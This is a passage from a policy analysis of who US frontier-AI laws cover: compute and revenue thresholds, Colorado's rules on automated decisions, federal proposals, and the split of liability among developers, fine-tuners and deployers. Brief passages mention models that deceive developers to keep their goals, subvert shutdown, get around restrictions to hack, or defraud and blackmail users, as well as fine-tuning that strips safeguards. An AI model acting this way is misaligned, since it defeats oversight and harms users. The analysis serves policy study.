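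All three statutes count later training towards the total, adding the compute used in the original training run to that used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs.) A developer that spends 9×10^25 FLOP on the first run and 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1×10^26 in total and exceeded the threshold. The statutes do not mention the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the European Commission counts in some cases.

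Under New York's amended law, the only numerical test for a model is 10^26 operations. Secondary sources disagree about whether the model must also have cost more than $100 million in compute, but the amending bill repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has no cost condition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains the confusion. The original RAISE bill combined a compute threshold with a $100 million cost threshold, and the final version adopted California's definition of a model instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), published after the governor signed the amendment, also gives only the compute figure.

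### The revenue tier

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The three states use the same figure and almost the same words. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries.

The laws therefore combine a model-based trigger, which determines whether a developer has any duties, with an entity-based threshold, which determines how heavy those duties are. Most of the heavier duties concern catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

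| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A basic transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | A safety framework, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months |
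| Registration | None | A disclosure statement and a share of the administrative costs in New York and Illinois |
| Outside audit | None | Every year in Illinois |
| Civil penalties for breaking these rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |

Revenue also determines whether the state can seek a penalty. California's penalty clause, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies only to large frontier developers. So do New York's clause and the one in an earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A smaller developer that never publishes its transparency report has broken the law, but none of these clauses lets the attorney general fine it. In California, safety staff can still sue a smaller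 developer that retaliates against whistleblowers.

The affiliate clause puts Alder in the heavier tier. Based on its own revenue of $300 million, Alder would be subject only to the lighter duties, but the clause adds the revenue of Alder's parent and sister companies, and the group's $5 billion is ten times the threshold.

Under the clause, Alder, rather than its parent, still has to write the safety framework and comply with it. The clause counts affiliates' revenue but not their compute. The definitions do not explain "control", so it is unclear whether an investor with a large minority stake and a few board seats would count as an affiliate.

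Because the test uses last year's revenue, the heavier duties can take effect late. If Alder were independent and its revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027, it would stay in the lighter tier until 2028, even if its most dangerous model came out in early 2027.

### Deployers and smaller models

The frontier laws impose no duties on Dale, the employer that ranks job applicants. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the New York law, companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. Even a bank with $50 billion in revenue that runs its lending on Alder's model has no duties under these laws, because the revenue threshold applies only to firms that have already met the compute test.

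The laws also leave out developers whose models fall below the compute threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that it might then need to legislate again. For now, it chose to avoid burdening those companies. A fixed threshold is also a problem because more models will pass it each year. An article on JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

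California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It can only recommend changes, so the training compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the Legislature amends it.

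Verification is a weakness for now, because a developer knows its own compute and the state usually does not. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. These lists will show which developers accept that the law applies to them, but they won't identify any that should have filed and didn't.

### Contractors, buyers and universities

Birch, the contractor, fine-tuned Alder's model for Cedar with a tiny fraction of the original compute. If Alder's training counts, the resulting model exceeds the compute threshold and appears to be a frontier model. But California and New York also require that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Neither Birch nor Cedar used nearly that much, so on the natural reading neither is a frontier developer.

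Illinois left those words out. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the original training run. A regulator could therefore argue that anyone who fine-tunes a model already above the compute threshold is training a frontier model, however little compute they add, which would bring in many small firms. But Illinois otherwise followed California so closely that a court may well treat the omission as tidier drafting rather than a change in scope.

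A contractor that carries out a whole frontier training run, however, is itself a frontier developer, even if it never offers the model to the public. If Alder had paid Birch to do all 3×10^26 FLOP of the original training, Birch would be a frontier developer because it would have trained a frontier model. Alder's status would depend on whether commissioning a run counts as "initiating" it. The word may be meant only to cover runs that have started but not finished, which would fit the reference to compute that the person "intends to use". The EU's definition of a provider is clearer because it expressly includes a firm that has someone else develop a model.

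If Alder had not "initiated" the run, the tier would depend on Birch's revenue rather than that of Alder's $5 billion group, and Alder could release the model without publishing a report. New York and Illinois partly address this problem by defining "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so a regulator there could try to treat Alder and Birch as a single developer. SB 53's own list of definitions does not include "person".

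The laws more clearly fail to cover the buyer of a finished model. Suppose Alder sells its weights, with all rights, to a larger company called Elm. Elm has neither trained the model nor initiated its training, so the purchase does not make it a frontier developer. Alder remains one in California and New York because it "has trained" the model, although it no longer decides who uses it. In New York a large developer must renew its disclosure statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", and Illinois has the same rule. The state should therefore learn of the sale from Alder, but Elm still has no duty to publish a safety framework.

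Elm's position changes if it is already a large frontier developer because of another model. Its framework must then apply to its "frontier models", which can easily be read to include one it bought. Elm's position also changes if it buys Alder itself and not just the weights, because Alder would remain the developer and Elm's revenue would count towards the $500 million.

Each state treats universities differently. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. The exemption depends on the activity as well as the institution, so a New York university that sold access to a frontier model could not rely on it for the sales. A Massachusetts university whose model operated in New York could not rely on it even for research. New York also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium.

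California's law has no exemption for universities, and neither does the engrossed Illinois text. Public universities in New York and Illinois might argue that they are not "persons", since the definition ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A private university could not make that argument, and if it trained a model above the threshold, it could fall into the tier with heavier obligations, because "annual gross revenues" is not limited to revenue from AI and would presumably include tuition and hospital fees.

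### Colorado's developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when someone uses automated decision-making technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person in one of seven areas, including employment, housing, lending and health care. It has no compute or revenue threshold. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gave the law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delayed it.

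An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. If Dale does business in Colorado, using the system to rank job applicants makes it a deployer, and it must notify applicants that it uses the technology. When the technology has materially influenced a rejection, Dale must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable. Dale has these duties because of how it uses the system, regardless of the purpose stated in Cedar's manual.

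Colorado's definition of a developer includes anyone doing business in the state who develops or sells the technology, makes a component meant for it, or deliberately changes a system's use so that the law applies to it. A contractor such as Birch can therefore be a developer alongside Cedar, and the law sets no minimum amount of compute. Alder probably isn't a developer, because it did not design or market its model as part of a hiring tool, and the law excludes a component maker that does not actually know about the integration.

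A developer's duties depend much more on how it presents its technology. It must document intended uses, training data and known limitations for deployers, but only where the technology was "marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold, or licensed" for consequential decisions. If Cedar sells a general office assistant and Dale uses it to rank applicants, Dale must still notify the applicants, but this rule doesn't require Cedar to give Dale documentation. Dale's change of purpose could make it a provider in the EU, but it would apparently remain a deployer in Colorado, where the law does not treat a firm as a developer if it develops a system for internal use and does not make it available to others.

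Colorado also exempts some organisations by legal status. Most of the law applies to a hospital covered by federal health-privacy law only when the hospital makes employment decisions. The hospital could therefore owe the law's full explanations to a nurse it rejected for a job because of an AI score, but not to a patient whose treatment depended on a similar score.

In discrimination cases, the Colorado General Assembly requires courts to decide how much fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. It also voids contract clauses that protect either of them from liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions, but a developer that has met its documentation duties can keep contractual protection from liability for uses it did not intend. Contracts thus count as evidence of a system's intended use.

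### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

Proposals for a federal law mostly keep the compute trigger but differ in their financial criteria. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The spending threshold applies to the total for all of a developer's models, whereas the cost test that New York dropped applied to an individual model.

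ARI's plan imposes duties only on developers that meet both conditions, so it has no tier with lighter duties. A test based on spending also covers different developers than one based on revenue. Each hypothetical developer in the table has trained a model with 3×10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | State frontier laws | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Alder on its own: $300 million revenue, $150 million training spend | Lighter duties | Full duties |
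| Alder within its $5 billion group, same spend | Heavier duties | Full duties |
| Start-up with no revenue, $1 billion training spend | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| Alder within its group, after cutting training spend to $20 million | Heavier duties in California and New York | No duties |

The start-up is the best argument for counting spending. Investors can pay for a very capable model years before it earns anything, and the state laws would leave its developer in the tier without civil penalties. But a developer could leave ARI's regime while millions of people still used its model, as the last row shows. ARI doesn't specify whether affiliates' spending counts, so Alder's result could depend on which company in the group pays for the chips.

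ARI defines "deployment" to include a developer's internal use, reasoning that a model can reach dangerous capabilities before the public has access to it. The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Large developers must still manage the risks of internal use and report on them, but a smaller developer that keeps its model in-house does not have to produce a transparency report for it. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute figure regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. States could still go further than the federal rules.

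OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the three state laws' approach into federal law and then override state rules on the same risks. It is less clear about whom it covers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that OpenAI promises to spare start-ups unnecessary burdens but never defines the threshold. The blueprint calls for yearly audits of "large frontier developers", the term the states use. If Congress also adopted the states' definition, Alder would fall into that class because of its group. Khan also warns that Congress might override the state laws before the federal system was working, which could temporarily leave developers that now have binding duties in California with none.

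Khan also mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that appeared at about the same time. It does not yet bind any developer.

The White House Accord of September 2026 has a purely formal trigger because it binds only the companies that signed it. Alder would have no obligations under it unless it had signed, whatever its compute, its spending or its group's revenue. Nobody has to measure anything to know who is bound, but a developer can avoid being bound by declining to sign.

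## Should the trigger be the company, the model or the use?

California, New York and Illinois look first at a model's training compute and then at its developer's revenue, while Colorado looks first at whether a system is used in decisions about people. Scholars disagree about which should come first, partly because they disagree about where the danger lies. A model can be risky because of its abilities, because its developer is careless, or because a customer uses it for something important.

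### Why legislators chose training compute

Legislators want to cover dangerous models, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so they have used training compute as a proxy. Toner and Fist, who summarised workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023, wrote that compute correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. They added that a high threshold automatically exempted small developers, because the largest models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

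A compute trigger also lets a regulator step in early, because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute to tests of ability partly for this reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expects that the operators of computing facilities could verify the amount used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden on industry would be light, since only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and each did so only once or twice a year.

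California's SB 1047 was the most prominent American bill to rely on this proxy. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a later amendment added the condition that the compute cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above 10^26 FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly accepted this and intended the threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

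In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that o1-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

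Models like o1-mini also do better when they have longer to work on a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticises existing compute thresholds for leaving out inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer questions after it has been trained. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance. But it would be hard to include in a legal trigger, because whoever runs the model decides how long it works. Once Alder has published its weights, it cannot know how much inference compute the model uses, let alone report the amount before training.

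### How well compute tracks capability

By August 2025 the same problem affected OpenAI's main product. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Better post-training, which comes after the model learns to predict text in pre-training, made this possible. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million, almost 90% less in total.

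Training compute still correlates with benchmark scores. Epoch AI can use a conventional model's scores to estimate its training compute to within a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores also depend on inference compute. Epoch AI also expected GPT-5's lower training compute to be an exception, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the training budget.

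An error of 2.2 times is still large when a legal duty depends on the figure. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold, but 2.2 times that is 1.4×10^26, which is above it. Outsiders could not tell from this estimate whether GPT-4.5 would have made OpenAI a frontier developer.

For the same reason, nobody can say exactly how many models now exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, as the first. It projects about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range from about 10 if investment disappoints to about 80 if it booms. By 2030 the range is 61 to 528. These numbers cover only notable models that had their own large training run, so a law that counted every modified version separately would cover more. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still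 listed the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Since the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, newer models have probably exceeded that figure, but their developers no longer disclose enough to estimate it.

The number of covered models can grow without adding covered firms, because one developer may train several models. But Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a fixed threshold will eventually cover many ordinary models and divert a small regulator from the most advanced ones.

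Better algorithms create the opposite problem. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, collects three lower estimates, of roughly three- to fourfold a year. A developer can therefore match last year's best models with far less compute and stay below the threshold.

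The usual answer is to update thresholds regularly, and the EU AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation. But legislators would first have to decide what the threshold is for. Toner and Fist point out that "frontier AI" can mean models at the cutting edge or models above some level of risk. A threshold has to rise to follow the cutting edge, but it has to fall to keep covering every model of a given ability. The table applies Epoch AI's two growth rates to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP set in September 2025, when California's law was signed.

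| Date | Threshold that follows the largest models | Threshold that catches models of constant ability |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| September 2026 | 5×10^26 FLOP | 1.7×10^25 FLOP |
| September 2027 | 2.5×10^27 FLOP | 2.8×10^24 FLOP |

After two years, the threshold that covers only frontier models is 900 times higher than the one that covers models as capable as the best of 2025. An unchanged threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers models that are no longer at the frontier and misses newer ones that match the best of 2025.

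*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". This is a fair criticism of a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe, but it is too harsh if regulators use the threshold only to decide which developers to look at first, the role that both *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and *Beyond Training* would leave to compute.

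### Capability triggers

A law could instead cover any model with a specified dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network unaided. Leading developers already do something similar voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework under which certain capabilities require stronger security and tighter controls on release. This kind of trigger would cover small models that are dangerous without covering huge ones that are harmless, and it would not need updating whenever algorithms improved.

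Ball and Ramakrishnan think such triggers are premature. Researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. In some experiments, for example, models seem to deceive their developers to keep their original goals, but researchers dispute whether this predicts their behaviour outside the laboratory. Dangerous properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests can miss failures that nobody has thought to look for.

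Capability triggers also give developers a reason to test less. If the law applies only to models with a dangerous ability, a developer that finds such an ability becomes subject to the law, but it can say it knows of none if it never looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

Developers have the strongest incentive to avoid testing their models when a test result decides whether the law applies at all. If a developer must test a model because of its training compute or the company's spending, it can't avoid the law by not testing, and the results can then determine its other obligations. The EU's rules for AI models work roughly this way, because training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP normally brings a duty to evaluate it. A developer could still choose easy tests, so someone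 else would have to set the tests or check them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a different measure, defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Outsiders can run many benchmarks on a released model, so the developer has less control over the result, and the standard rises automatically as AI improves. But a model would drop out of coverage once it fell more than a year behind, even if it was still as dangerous as when it was released. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether its model would qualify.

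Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much harsher capability trigger in a bill they introduced in September 2026 and summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

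The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen explains that the bill lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

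Schlangen argues that this would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories already have. The best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If that description is accurate, Schlangen is right. The meaning of "greatly" is debatable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. But a system that automates research has the trait even if it does not greatly accelerate that research.

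The sponsors may not see this as a drafting error, since they want a pause anyway. In their summary, the new agency also supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that they expect some systems to have them. But if possessing a system with a listed trait is illegal, a company that discovers the trait is in breach before it can remove it.

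The penalties would strengthen the incentive not to test. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", and a developer's own test report might become evidence against it. The bill covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer that deliberately avoided testing might still be liable. But a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the developer knew of the risk and ignored it, which is harder when nobody has run the tests.

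### The case for covering the company

In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed instead to cover companies that spend, or plan to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. These companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can understand a budget more easily than a training method. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

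Their main argument is that some of the worst risks are not tied to any particular model. Suppose Alder guards an important algorithm badly, and a foreign government steals it and uses it to train powerful models. Or suppose Alder fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its internal safety systems, or Alder quietly abolishes the committee meant to prevent such things. A rule about how Alder handles its models would not address any of these failures.

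Other risks come from several models working together. A developer might have a very capable AI agent that has no dangerous information about biology, and a much weaker model that has some. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they might help someone make a weapon. Developers also run many copies of small models in parallel, each working on part of a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. When a developer uses a model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, the danger also depends partly on the staff, strategies and other systems around it.

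These examples show that some duties should cover the whole company, but not that the trigger has to be a feature of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that letting one large model trigger company-wide duties would bring many of the same benefits, and they call this hybrid a possible "sensible, intermediate step". The state frontier laws already come close to it, since the compute test brings a developer under the law and some of the duties concern how the company is run.

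The choice of trigger matters when a company does a lot of research without training a very large model. Suppose Alder had spent $2 billion in a year on 30 models, each trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, which it then ran together as a team of agents. No model would cross the American threshold, but Alder would be well over the spending threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. A research budget includes those experiments, which a count of the compute used to train the finished model may leave out.

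A company trigger also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. If each new model requires a report, the law must define how much change makes a model new. A low threshold would require a report for every small adjustment, while a high one could miss a change that later proved important. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each covered company report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems, however it divides them into models. The same approach works for published descriptions of how models should behave. A company could write one for all its models or several for different ones, as long as each public model had an up-to-date description.

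They would also require a report between those intervals when a company makes a major decision that is likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Someone would still have to judge what "substantial" means, but the dispute would be about capability and risk, which the law is meant to address, rather than whether an update deserves a new version number.

The proposed trigger also has a definition problem, because only research aimed at broadly capable AI counts towards the $1 billion. A company with a large budget for robotics or drug discovery could argue that much of its work has a narrower aim. Counting research spending therefore raises questions similar to Ball and Ramakrishnan's about counting compute, although accountants and tax authorities have long experience with the spending questions.

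A spending threshold would also need updating. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. That is an 80% increase in a year, compared with roughly fivefold growth in the compute behind frontier language models. This supports the claim that spending thresholds become outdated more slowly than compute thresholds, at least for OpenAI.

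### Do the objections to company triggers survive?

The first objection is that a developer could avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing legal doctrines make it possible to look through such structures, and that the small number of companies at the frontier should make such a split obvious. This is largely convincing when a company splits an existing laboratory in two, but less so when independent firms form a real partnership and each pay for part of the work. In either case, the statute would need a clause on groups of companies, which their sample text lacks. Adding one would address the objection, so it is not a reason to reject the trigger.

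Their second objection, that dangerous models may come from companies below the threshold, is more serious. Suppose Alder spends $400 million a year on research and the rest of its group does no AI research. Alder has trained a model with three times the compute of the American threshold and published the weights for anyone to use. The spending trigger would still not cover Alder, even with a clause on groups.

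Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company regulation may not be enough if highly dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced developers would keep creating risks that nobody else does. They admit they have no "very good answer" for everyone else. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier were building the dangerous systems. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident that society should invest in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

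More recent evidence makes the objection more urgent. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The same page reported that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, so wider access had not yet visibly increased harm to the public. But if harm does follow, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss some of the firms responsible.

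The objection therefore still holds, but it only weakly favours a compute threshold, because better algorithms also let small firms build capable models below one. A law could reduce the gap by covering any developer that either spends $1 billion or trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, which would cover Alder. It would still miss a smaller firm that matched Alder's model two years later with about 1/36 of the compute, on Epoch AI's estimate. To cover that firm, the regulator would need the power to designate individual models by their capability, as the European Commission can.

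### The case for regulating uses

Dale's applicants could lose out on a job because of a crude scoring program trained in an afternoon on one computer. Neither a spending threshold nor a compute threshold would protect them. Toner and Fist argue more generally that many of AI's harms, including algorithmic discrimination and disinformation, do not come mainly from the most advanced systems.

Rules on use can also be proportionate. The same model may write party invitations for one customer and decide insurance claims for another, and only the second use needs safeguards. The damage a mistake causes depends on the conditions of use, for example whether a person checks the result and whether the claimant can appeal. The customer usually knows these conditions better than the developer does. Supporters add that developers can still experiment without a licence, because the duties arise only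 when someone puts the technology to a sensitive use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules on models because use-based rules apply to far more people. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make certain decisions about consumers. These included any decision that could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan, health care or other listed services and opportunities, or the terms on which they got it.

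Read literally, that definition covers many small steps before the final decision. If an employer advertises a job on social media, the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advert and therefore who applies, so the employer might have to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment. The same might be true if the employer used a chatbot to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, but they also say the bill did not apply to users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small, so a larger employer would be a better example.

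An algorithm that showed a job advert mainly to men would affect women's chances of getting the job, and a discrimination law could reasonably address that. But it seems unreasonable to make the employer assess an algorithm that it can't inspect when the platform could do so. Legislators could move that duty to the platform and still use the advert as a trigger.

Legislators can also narrow the definition of "decision". Colorado's law excludes outputs that play only a minimal part in a decision, and the European Commission's draft guidelines could exempt some tools that only help to word a job description. So HB 1709 is good evidence against a very broad definition, but much weaker evidence against use-based rules in general.

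Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry more broadly about innovation. New general-purpose technologies tend to bring the most benefit when many people try them in different ways, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect heavy paperwork to push decisions about AI up to senior managers or deter companies from using it at all. Their prediction is plausible, but HB 1709 did not become law in that form, so there is no record of how employers would have responded.

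Better drafting cannot make a use-based rule address risks that arise before anyone uses a model. If training makes a model deceptive, the customer receives it with that flaw and will rarely be able to detect it. The customer may even be the victim, for instance if an AI system defrauds or blackmails its users. A thief can steal a model from the laboratory before its release, when there is no deployer to regulate. A use-based rule could cover a developer's own use of a model to trade on financial markets, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, but it would come too late for a failure during training.

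They accept that some uses of AI may need their own rules, and their plan leaves out narrow systems, such as software for processing insurance claims. A legislature could therefore choose a different trigger for each duty. It could require Dale to explain its rejections because it uses AI in hiring, and require a large developer to protect its laboratory because of how much it spends on research.

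## Who should carry the duty when several firms shape one system?

If Dale's system ranks older applicants unfairly, the cause may be Alder's original training, Birch's choice of examples, Cedar's instructions or Dale's cut-off score. A trigger based on use can establish that someone owes a duty, but here four firms contributed to the result. If the law gave all four the same duty, they would repeat one another's work, or each would assume that another had done it.

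### The least-cost avoider

Tort law lets people sue over harm even when they have no contract with whoever caused it. One of its principles for cases involving several parties comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "least-cost avoider," the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it would prevent.

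Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, compared this approach with an older test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under Hand's test, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose a $100,000 safety test would have removed a 1% chance of $20 million in damage. The expected harm was $200,000, so skipping it was negligent. A court using Hand's test has to make this calculation itself, often years later. Under their preferred test, the court asks only which party was best placed to make the calculation and act on the result, and that party bears the loss.

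Their approach suits AI because developers usually know more than courts about what a precaution would cost. But it is easiest to apply when there is one injurer and one victim. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) treat harm by several wrongdoers as a separate topic in their encyclopedia chapter. In the invented chain, different firms have the knowledge, the control and the money.

| Firm | What it knows | What it can change | Whether it can pay |
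|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | How it trained the original model and its safeguards | The model before release, but not the copies afterwards | Yes, especially with its group's $5 billion in revenue |
| Birch | Which examples it used and how its tests went | The fine-tuning | Perhaps not, if it is a small contractor |
| Cedar | What the modified model is for | The instructions, and whether to publish | Depends on its size |
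| Dale | Who applies and how much the ranking counts | The cut-off, human review, and whether to use the system at all | Probably, for claims about its own hiring |

A firm's ability to pay is not part of the principle, but it affects whether the principle works. If Birch has $50,000 in assets, a possible $20 million judgment gives it little more reason to be careful than a possible $50,000 one, and most victims would go uncompensated. Compulsory insurance could help.

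The cheapest avoider of unfair rankings depends on how many employers use the model. Suppose Dale can audit its own results for $20,000, while Cedar would have to spend $100,000 to test and correct the model. Dale is the cheaper avoider if it is the only user, but if six employers each pay for an audit, the total is $120,000, and Cedar could do the work once for less. Cedar still cannot find problems that Dale creates with its own cut-off, so Dale needs a smaller duty of its own.

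Another risk is that Birch's work leaves the model more willing to help strangers make weapons, and Dale can do nothing about it. Birch or Cedar could detect this by repeating Alder's safety tests, but only if Alder has shared them. A legislator can therefore change who the cheapest avoider is by requiring Alder to share its tests.

### How modifying a model raises risk

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how to divide duties between the upstream developers that build general-purpose models and the downstream developers that modify them. Downstream developers here include any actor that fine-tunes someone else's model or changes it in another way, for instance by adding software that lets it act as an agent. The paper does not cover firms that use a model unchanged.

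Modifying a model can raise risk by weakening its safeguards. Williams and colleagues report that this can be fairly cheap, can leave the model's abilities largely intact, and can happen by accident when a developer fine-tunes on harmless data. The experiments they cite date from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how easily it arises in today's models.

A modification can also make the model more capable. Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute a developer would have needed to get the same benchmark gain as each technique they studied. For most techniques, the answer was more than a fivefold increase, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Birch used about 0.17% of Alder's compute. If its work brought a fivefold gain at some task, Cedar's model would perform that task like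 one trained with 1.5×10^27 FLOP, yet Birch would remain far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models.

Actual harm is harder to document. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce", possibly because news reports rarely establish whether anyone had modified the model involved. They think modified image models plausibly produced some of the sexual deepfakes in the news, but could not confirm it.

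### Regulate downstream, upstream or neither

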